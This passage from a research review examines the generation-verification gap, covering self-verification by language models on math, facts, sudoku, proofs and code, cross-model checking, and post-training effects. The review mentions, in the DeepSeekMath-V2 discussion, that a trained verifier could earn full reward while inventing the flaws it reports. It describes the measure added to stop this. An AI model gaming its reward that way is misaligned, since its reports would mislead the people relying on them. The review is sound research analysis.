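Song and colleagues tested seven families of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two sets of math problems, GSM8K (1,320 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). The model then judged each answer once. Depending on the method, it gave a probability that the answer was correct, reasoned in writing to a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

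The table gives their results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K when each model kept only the answers it had marked 8 or higher.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
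| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap rises with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. The absolute gap reaches about 2 points at 4 billion parameters and changes little after that. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training), so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount. This is only a rough pattern, because the slope differs between families and the line is fitted to only three models in two of them. The pattern also depends on how the models score answers. When they gave a probability of "Correct" instead of a mark, filtering made the answers of the 14-billion and 32-billion models worse.

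Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, reporting that the gap was zero or negative under nearly every method for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Their full results fit this description for the Qwen-1.5 model, but the Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points when it kept the answers it gave the highest probability of being correct. With written verdicts, all three models gained less than a point.

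A growing relative gap does not prove that larger models are better judges. Dividing the verifier gain from Section 1 by the room for improvement, 1 − *a*, gives

relative gain = *a*(*T* − *F*) ÷ *q*, where *q* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*.

If a verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate (*T*) than wrong ones (*F*), and neither rate changes, filtering achieves a larger fraction of the possible improvement in accuracy as the generator's accuracy *a* rises. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, filtering raises accuracy by 6.4 points, or 9% of the possible improvement. With a generator that is right 75% of the time, the same verifier raises accuracy by 5 points, or 20% of the possible improvement. The fraction more than doubles although the verifier is no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.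 When a model that checks its own answers grows, the generator and verifier change together, so measuring how size affects verification requires changing one role at a time.

### Changing the verifier and the generator separately

Song and colleagues had every model in the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families judge the answers of every other model in its family. The tables give the gap on GSM8K in percentage points, with answers marked from 1 to 10. Each row is a generator, with its accuracy in brackets, and each column is a verifier.

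| Qwen-2 generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26%) | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B (49%) | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B (76%) | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B (82%) | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

| Llama-2 generator | 7B verifier | 13B verifier | 70B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (12%) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 4.51 |
| 13B (22%) | 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.96 |
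| 70B (48%) | 0.32 | 0.94 | 3.44 |

The gap nearly always grows with the size of the verifier and mostly shrinks with the size of the generator, when the other model is held fixed. The shrinkage is strong for Qwen-2 but weak for Llama-2, where the 70-billion-parameter verifier had a slightly larger gap on the 13-billion model's answers than on the 7-billion model's. A verifier much weaker than the generator can reduce accuracy, as when the smallest Qwen-2 model lowered the accuracy of the largest by 3 points.

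The diagonal of each table shows self-verification, where the same model generates and judges. Larger models do both better, and in the Qwen-2 family these improvements have nearly cancelling effects on the gap from 1.5 billion parameters upward, so the absolute gap stays roughly flat (2.78, 1.97 and 2.28 points).

Stronger generators leave less room for improvement, but this only partly explains why the Qwen-2 gap shrinks. The 72-billion-parameter verifier removed about 29% of the 0.5-billion generator's errors, 22% of the 7-billion generator's and 12% of its own, calculated by dividing each gap by the generator's error rate. That share would have risen if *T* and *F* had stayed constant, so the verifier must have been worse at telling right from wrong among the stronger models' answers. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators make errors that are hard to detect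 (Section 2).

### What post-training changes

When Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on post-trained versions of the models, the relative gap no longer rose steadily with size for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It did for Llama-2, but that comparison included only three models. Song and colleagues take this as a reason to study base models, since post-training adds influences that are hard to separate, and some developers already include a round of self-improvement in it. Their scaling result does not cover post-trained models, which are the kind people use.

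Lu and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 37 in all, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were post-trained. The nine benchmarks ranged from logic puzzles and math to general knowledge. Each verifier generated its reasoning and then labeled an answer correct or incorrect. They compared self-verification with verification by other models, both of different sizes within the same family and from different families. They counted the base and post-trained versions of a model as different families.

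Among the post-trained models, self-verification brought the smallest gains, and verification by a model from a different family brought the largest. Gains from self-verification were minimal for the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and larger for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The DeepSeek models here are small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model R1, so the two models in a "cross-family" pair can share an origin.

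Lu and colleagues say they disagree with Song and colleagues about whether the gap from self-verification increases with pre-training compute, and suggest that the age of the models explains the disagreement. But Song and colleagues claimed an increase only for the relative gap. Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, which is an absolute quantity, and Song and colleagues' absolute gap did not grow with size either. The two studies largely agree on absolute gaps, which are the closest they come to a shared measure. Lu and colleagues did not report the relative gap, so whether it grows or shrinks among strong reasoning models remains open.

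In their comparison of base and post-trained models, post-training improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%, which left less room for verification to improve it further. When these models judged their own answers, post-training made them reject fewer correct ones but accept more wrong ones, and the verifier gain fell. When they judged answers from other model families, the gain rose, especially for Qwen3.

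The gain falls partly because a model that has improved so much has fewer errors left to remove. That doesn't explain the rise in false acceptances, because the false positive rate is calculated over wrong answers only. The wrong answers that survived post-training are probably harder to spot than those the base version judged, which could explain the rise. The model may also have become more lenient toward its own reasoning. Its improvement at judging answers from other model families makes a general loss of judgment unlikely.

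It is also unclear which part of post-training is responsible. Lu and colleagues point to reasoning post-training, because both Qwen families went through it, but the post-trained models differ from the base models in instruction training too. *Beyond Solving*, the version of the study listed for the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes the effect to "post-training" in general.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on math problems for 1,000 steps, rewarding only correct answers. During training, the smallest model solved more problems without becoming correspondingly better at judging its own solutions. All three models also judged solutions from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after training. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model,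 fell by 4.6 for the 3-billion-parameter model and rose by 4.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding correct answers does not seem to make a model a reliably better judge of another model's work, so the cross-family improvement that Lu and colleagues found may come from some other part of post-training.

### Whether unprompted checking explains the small gains

Strong reasoning models gain little from self-verification, and Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because they already check themselves while solving a problem. To test this, they searched the solutions of all 21 post-trained models for words and phrases such as "wait", "let me check", "mistake" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

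The pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only four families, which also differ in age, accuracy and solution length. A longer solution has more chances to contain any given word. Counting such words is also a very crude measure of checking, because a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same step unchanged. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a similar list on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and "wait" alone accounted for about 97.2% of the instances found.

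*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens after a reasoning model first reaches an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight models, including one Qwen3 model and one DeepSeek model that Lu and colleagues also tested. Another language model marked every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and human raters found 94% of a sample of these marks reasonable. An exact program then checked whether each answer was correct.

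More than 90% of the re-checks ended with the same answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. A low share of corrections is expected when most first answers are right, so the effect on accuracy is more informative. The text the models wrote after their first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

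If unprompted checks had already caught most of the errors that a separate verifier could catch, they should have raised accuracy by more than this, at least on the harder benchmarks, where a single attempt succeeded only 30–80% of the time. Kang and colleagues' method misses any checking that a model does before its first answer, such as catching an arithmetic error halfway through, so Lu and colleagues' explanation could still hold for such checks.

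Kang and colleagues also trained two older models on solutions with different amounts of re-checking. Models trained on solutions cut off at the sixth appearance of an answer scored about 4 points higher than those trained on solutions cut off at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference. Frequent re-checking may therefore be a sign that training has improved a model's problem solving, rather than the cause of the improvement.

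A direct test would stop a model before its unprompted checks and measure whether a separate verdict then helps more. Kang and colleagues cut the checks short, which shortened the reasoning text by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9%, but they did not add a separate verdict. Without that test, the keyword counts show only that the models with little to gain from self-verification often write as if they were checking.

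### Errors that resemble the verifier's own

A separate check may also add little because the model repeats its mistake when it checks. Lu and colleagues found some support for this when they compared how similar two models' solutions were with how well one model judged the other's solutions. They used 12 post-trained models, which gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. To measure similarity, they used a text-comparison model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, then measured how close the lists were for the same problems.

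Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's, both within and across model families. Across families, the verifier gain fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different similarity score, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. They adjusted this score because every model assigns higher probability to the plain, short solutions that some generators write. False acceptances again rose with similarity.

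This is a correlation, and similarity could be a proxy for other factors. Two strong reasoning models both write long solutions with a lot of backtracking, and a strong generator's errors are hard for any verifier to detect. Separating a model's leniency toward its own errors from these effects requires several verifiers to judge the same wrong answers.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that can read images. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how convincing each generator's errors are to all verifiers, the paper found that each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A verifier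 that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and about 89% at 8.5.

The models probably accepted their own wrong answers because they misread the image again, rather than because they recognised their own style. When they answered the same question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. This fits Sun and colleagues' account of lenient grading, in which the verifier solves the problem itself and compares the answers (Section 2). Medical images may be an extreme case, since checking an answer can mean reading the whole image again, whereas a step in algebra can often be checked on its own.

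### Measurements on models from 2026

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the self-verification measurements of Song and colleagues or Lu and colleagues on the current leading models. The largest models in both studies have 72 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. Davidson and colleagues tested flagship models, but only on factual questions (Section 4). The other recent studies each address only part of the question.

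In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, a much larger model in the Qwen3 family, score 12 of its own answers to each problem and choose the best. This did worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer, on five of seven benchmarks, and was level or 0.1 points ahead on the other two. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's own scoring chose a correct answer 26.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the majority vote, although at least one of the 12 answers was correct for 53.0% of the questions. A second generator, DeepSeek-V3.2, also gained less from scoring by a single model than from agreement between models. The results fit Lu and colleagues' finding, but they do not measure the gap as Song and colleagues define it. A majority vote is usually better than a single answer drawn at random, so a model could do worse than the vote and still improve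 on its average answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models check solutions for illegitimate shortcuts to the correct answer. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models', which the paper interprets as mild leniency by GPT-5.2 toward its own work. GPT-5.2 may take fewer shortcuts than the other models, which could explain some of the difference. The two other judges flagged 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so it was stricter with its own work than they were.

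*Judging another model's answers.* *Trust but Verify* (2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as generator with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-5.5 answered 45.6% correctly. After the two models had exchanged arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 52% of the answers, and 59.0% of these were correct. This implies a true positive rate of about 67% and a false positive rate of about 39%. The verifier gain was 13.4 points, which is considerable for such strong models. But each question had only one final answer, so the gain comes from leaving nearly half of the questions unanswered, and the verifier may mostly have recognised hard questions rather than wrong answers (Section 1). The result also can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have judged its own answers any worse.

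*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) compared a model's review of its own work with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and documentation, and 150 errors were then planted in them. Claude reviewed the work in a fresh session, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than Claude, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors together, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by each, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. The study is small, and some of Claude's reviews survive only as transcripts. Planting the errors also affects the comparison, because Claude had not made these mistakes itself and had no reason to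 repeat them.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares six models only on judging, using olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the difference between smaller and larger models came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often on average. The wording of the instructions mattered more than size. One strict prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, and combining 12 calls with varied prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B up to the level of the largest models in several tests.

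Scale may matter more when the verifier has to be a program. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well 19 models write executable checks for the work of AI agents. On a normalised form of balanced accuracy, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, and the weakest model scored 10.6. Every model's checks were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, and even the most permissive model's checks accepted only 70.2% of valid solutions. The models in Jin and colleagues' study usually erred in the opposite direction, so scale does not push verifiers toward the same kind of mistake in every verdict format.

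Neither of the last two studies measured how often the same models solve the problems, so neither yields a gap. Using a model from one family to verify answers from another could also become less useful as models improve, because the two would more often make the same mistake. Song Tae-Eun cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that larger and more accurate models have more correlated errors. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

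### Two reasons for a shrinking gap

A gap can shrink because the generator makes few errors or because the verifier no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The two cases can look similar, as these invented figures show. Both columns start from the 60% generator and its verifier in Section 1, where filtering gained 20 points. One column improves only the generator, and the other changes only the verifier.

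| | Fewer errors left | Worse checking |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 80% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 98.1% | 62.8% |
| Verifier gain | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Share of the room gained | 61% | 7% |

The verifier gain is about 3 points in both cases. When the generator leaves fewer errors, the verifier still removes most of them. When the verifier checks less accurately, more than a third of the answers it accepts are wrong, and its verdict gives the user almost no information. This difference shows up in the relative gain and the false positive rate, but not in the verifier gain.

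Song and colleagues' base models are closer to the case of fewer errors, because larger models gained a larger share of the possible improvement. Lu and colleagues' post-trained models became more accurate but also accepted more of their own wrong answers. They got better at judging answers from other model families, so their checking got worse only on their own errors. Some of the errors that remain after training are ones the model cannot detect, and asking it for more verdicts will not find them if it makes the same mistake each time.

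## How the gap changes with the type of task

Some of the largest reported gaps are on factual questions, and on sudoku most models gained nothing from checking their own answers. Checking would be expected to help a lot with puzzles and very little with facts, because a verifier can test a finished sudoku against the rules without solving the puzzle, but it can test a date only against its own memory.

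### Facts

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions, reasoning that a model's ability to answer depends only on whether the fact appeared in its training data, so checking its answer adds little. They tested 21 base models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. The models answered between 6% and 46% of the questions correctly and then judged their own answers, with the probability of "Correct" as the score. Filtering answers by this score raised no model's accuracy by as much as one point and lowered some models' accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

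Davidson and colleagues studied when each ability appears during training. They invented 150 facts in six subject areas, such as medicine and politics, so they could control how often each fact appeared in training. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models were Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2, each in a version with 3 to 4 billion parameters and a version with 11 to 14 billion. Throughout training, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. The training sentences included none of these questions.

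Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could state them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but almost never produce the correct one. With more training the two abilities usually converged, and did so faster in larger models, although the small Phi-4 kept a gap to the end. The training loss, the error score that developers monitor, can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes, so developers can't detect either change from it.

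The ability to state the invented facts was the last the models gained, and the first they lost when Davidson and colleagues went on to train them on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. They lost it quickly, while their ability to verify the facts declined more slowly and then levelled off. The ability to verify stayed higher in the larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

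In a third experiment, they changed the answer to each invented question and rewrote every training sentence to match. The models switched to stating the new answer, but as verifiers they still accepted the old one as well as the new one, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was now wrong. Real text often leaves this out too, since an article about a new prime minister rarely adds that the previous one no longer holds the office.

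Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave similarly, using facts that the web covers unevenly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3 models about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The false statements were close to the true ones, with prices within 2% of the real ones and scores off by at most ten points.

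The models could neither state nor verify facts about events with little coverage. They could verify but not state facts about events with more coverage, and they could do both for events with the most coverage. They did not fully reach this last stage for lottery numbers in any year.

Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to low, stated the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each version. If its two answers are independent, it accepts only the true score in 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

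These figures give GPT-5.4 a balanced accuracy of 84%, 34 points above its accuracy at stating scores. That overstates the gap, because guessing alone earns a balanced accuracy of 50% (Section 1). On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 100, GPT-5.4 scores 68 for judging and about 50 for stating, so the gap is about half as large.

### Why the two groups disagree about facts

If GPT-5.4 judged its own basketball scores as well as it judged the supplied ones, filtering would raise the accuracy of its scores from 50% to 87%, but Song and colleagues' models gained nothing from that kind of filtering.

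Much of the difference probably comes from the source of the wrong answers, since a model's own errors are likely to be harder for it to reject than supplied ones (Section 1). Filtering also needs a mix of right and wrong answers to the same question. If a fact is new to the model, all 128 of its answers are likely to be wrong, and if the model has learned the fact well, nearly all of them will be right.

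Davidson and colleagues instead suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough for the gap to close (Section 1). That is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 6% to 46%. It could be true if each model knew most of the facts either thoroughly or not at all, but nobody has tested this for these models.

The two groups also obtained verdicts differently. Song and colleagues used a probability from base models, while Davidson and colleagues had post-trained models reason in writing first. This is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ, because the probability method gave many of the same base models gaps of several points on grade-school math. A better test would have models sample and judge their own answers while learning invented facts. Davidson and colleagues give a formula for a model judging its own answers, but they leave best-of-n and similar methods for separate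 study.

### Smaller models and longer reasoning

Davidson and colleagues also compared models of three sizes from each company. The medium and small models are *distilled*, meaning the developer trained them partly to imitate a larger model. The table averages results over the stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The reported gap is balanced accuracy minus the accuracy of stated answers. The last column is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (*T* − *F*), calculated from the two columns of verdicts.

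| Model | States the fact | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements | Reported gap (points) | *T* − *F* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 28 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 18 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 20 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 31 | 34 |

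The reported gap widens as the models get smaller, and the paper concludes that distillation widens it. But the distilled models are also smaller than the originals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. The smaller models are also worse at telling true statements from false ones, as the falling values in the last column show. GPT-5.4 nano has the largest gap in the table, although it accepted 71% of false statements and only 49% of true ones, so filtering answers with its verdicts would make them worse. Its gap is large only because it never stated a correct answer. It often refused to answer, whereas no model refused to give a verdict.

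Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how often any model stated a fact correctly. A model can't reason its way to a basketball score it never stored, as it can to a missing step in algebra. In the GPT-5.4 models, the extra effort mainly increased the share of statements they accepted. GPT-5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true statements and from 46% to 57% for false ones. *T* − *F* rose from 25 to 34 points, so its verdicts became somewhat more informative. Little changed in the two larger Gemini models, and *T* − *F* fell in Flash Lite.

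The commercial models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song held a given rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held that rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and had faded by five weeks.

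A second model helps less with checking facts than its error rate suggests, because its mistakes overlap with the first model's. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17.2% of the time, 2.3 times the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Some verdicts also depended on guesses about the test. In one lottery question, a model accepted the numbers as genuine because it reasoned that statements in prompts like this one usually match the real record.

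### Puzzles

Song and colleagues gave their base models 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4 by 4 grid, each with exactly one solution. The models reasoned in writing both to solve the puzzles and to check their solutions. The table shows the largest base model from each family.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | +5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | +1.2 |
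| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | −0.9 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | −1.8 |

Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to almost 26%, a much bigger gain than any model made on grade-school math with written verdicts. No smaller base model gained more than 0.3 points. Size alone was not enough, since filtering left Llama-2 70B with no correct answers.

Checking a 4 by 4 sudoku should have been easy in theory. A solution is correct if it keeps the printed numbers and each of the four rows, four columns and four boxes contains the numbers 1 to 4. The rows, columns and boxes require 12 checks. If a verifier got each check wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 7% of correct grids. But it would pass about 0.1% of grids with one wrong number, because it would have to miss the errors in a row, a column and a box and still get the other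 nine checks right. Acceptance would therefore multiply the odds that a grid is correct by about 64. A generator that is right 2% of the time would reach about 57% accuracy if it could make enough attempts.

Even a careless verifier should therefore improve accuracy greatly if it does the checks. The smaller models' results suggest that they were not really doing the checks, even though the instructions explained how to verify a grid. Song and colleagues think that most models saw plenty of math checking in pre-training but little sudoku checking, so only the strongest could work out how to do it. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

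Lu and colleagues found a broader split between types of task. Four of their nine benchmarks had higher verifier gains, and higher judging accuracy for a given answering accuracy. These were two sets of math problems, 9 by 9 sudokus with 12 empty cells, and 3SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The other five were graduate-level science questions, commonsense questions, two sets of academic questions, and the multiplication of two 4 by 4 matrices. Models gained little from judging their own answers on any of the nine, so the split matters mostly when one model judges another's work.

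Lu and colleagues point out that sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but little time to check, whereas checking the answer to a knowledge question takes about as much knowledge as answering it. Their point about solving time is weaker than it looks, because their 3SAT problems had at most eight variables and could be solved by trying at most 256 combinations.

They also write that verifying a matrix product offers no shortcut, but the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published one in the 1970s. The verifier multiplies a random list of numbers by the two matrices in turn and, separately, by the proposed product, then compares the results. For 4 by 4 matrices this takes 48 multiplications instead of 64, a small saving that grows with the size of the matrices. Whether a task offers a shortcut therefore depends on the methods available to the verifier.

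The knowledge benchmarks could also hide a gap because, in their standard form, they are multiple-choice tests. A model "generates" an answer by picking from a short list, so generation and verification both involve recognition. This leaves little room for any gap between recalling and recognising a fact to appear.

### Written proofs

Models can check short answers to math problems almost perfectly against an answer key. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 517 of 525 correct answers to olympiad problems and 1 of 275 wrong ones.

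A proof has no final answer to match, so Luong and colleagues also built a proof grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines along with the proof. Its marks correlated well with those of experts, but Luong and colleagues did not consider it a full substitute and used expert marks for all their main results. Models did far worse on proofs than on short answers. GPT-5 answered 65.6% of 400 short-answer problems correctly but earned 20.0% of the points from expert graders on 30 advanced proof problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.8% and 3.8%. The two sets contain different problems, so part of the drop may come from a difference in difficulty.

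The ground truth for a proof is usually an expert's mark, which is uncertain. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts marked proofs by three models on a scale from 0 to 7, and 41% of the proofs were marked by more than one expert. On those proofs, the experts' marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Experts can also apply different standards. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares seven models with human experts on university-level proofs and grades each proof against two rubrics. One rubric lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. A model that accepts a terse proof may therefore be right under one rubric and wrong under the other, so its false positive rate depends on the rubric.

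Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, write that there was no generation-verification gap for proofs in ordinary language. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. The team at DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier. Experts gave sample proofs a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs.

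A verifier can earn full reward this way while inventing the flaws it reports, because the reward depends only on its score. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding this model's judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The same model measured that quality, so the increase is not independent evidence that the reports improved. Shao and colleagues also observed that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which amounts to a gap between two kinds of verification.

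At first, when their generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The final model was trained to assess its own work, and it wrote and checked proofs without the separate verifier. Experts confirmed that it solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 of its own checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

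This is good evidence that training can create a gap where none existed, although it comes from only 24 competition problems. In a further experiment on 31 olympiad problems, the model's own verifier scored the results, so the experiment shows that the generator learned to satisfy the verifier, but not that the verifier was right.

Requiring a proof to pass several checks matters most when correct proofs are rare. The best model in Naik and colleagues' comparison of proof graders had a balanced accuracy of 87.7% (Section 3). A similar verifier might accept 90% of correct proofs and 15% of flawed ones. If half of the proofs are correct, 86% of those it accepts would be correct. If only 5% are correct, that figure drops to 24%. Requiring three passes would raise it to 92% if the checks made independent mistakes, but would also reject 27% of correct proofs.

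*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off in practice. Accepting a proof only on a unanimous vote gave higher precision than a majority vote but missed more of the correct proofs. The best cheap open models matched leading commercial ones on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost, though the best model varied between samples and benchmarks.

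Machine-checked proofs avoid most of these problems. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. Unless that program has a bug, the false positive rate is zero, so every accepted proof is correct even if only 5% of a generator's formal proofs are. The true positive rate is lower, however, because the program rejects a sound argument until someone has spelled it out in full.

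However, the program checks only the formal statement, so someone has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a statement that looks like the original can mean something else. Checking the match again takes reading and judgement, but the reader only has to compare two statements instead of following a whole proof.

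### Code

A code test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it checks that result exactly but nothing else. For example, if all the tests for a median function use lists with an odd number of entries, a function that works only on such lists will pass. Tests can also reject correct code, for instance by requiring a specific error message that isn't in the task description.

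Models that write their own checks tend to reject valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (Section 3), even the most permissive model's checks accepted only about 70% of them.

Researchers usually treat a benchmark's tests as ground truth, but the tests can be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real reported issues in open-source software, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, 27.6% of the total, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which is about one in six problems across the whole benchmark even if all the others are sound.

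Errors like these distort a measured gap. Suppose a generator solves 60 of 100 problems and a perfect verifier accepts exactly those 60, but the tests wrongly fail ten of them. A researcher would record an accuracy of 50% for the generator and a false positive rate of 20% for the verifier. The recorded verifier gain would be 33 points, although the true gain is 40. A verifier that made the same ten mistakes as the tests would get a perfect score.

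### Producing work without being able to judge it

West and colleagues argued in 2023 that models might be better at generating than at understanding (Section 1). Davidson and colleagues reply that West's group tested a different class of task, and they leave open why the two gaps are in opposite directions.

Their updating experiment shows the same reversal under controlled conditions. After the update, a model stated the new answer correctly but also accepted the old one. When the wrong candidate is the old answer, *T* and *F* are therefore both high, and the model's verdict gives almost no information about which answer is correct.

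Davidson and colleagues draw a distinction from earlier work on databases of facts that helps to explain this. A model states an answer when it ranks that answer above the alternatives, but to verify an answer it has to decide whether the answer meets a fixed standard, and two rival answers can both meet it. If this explanation is right, asking the model to choose between the two answers would turn verification back into ranking, and it might then pick the new one. Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and the method would not help when all the answers offered are wrong.

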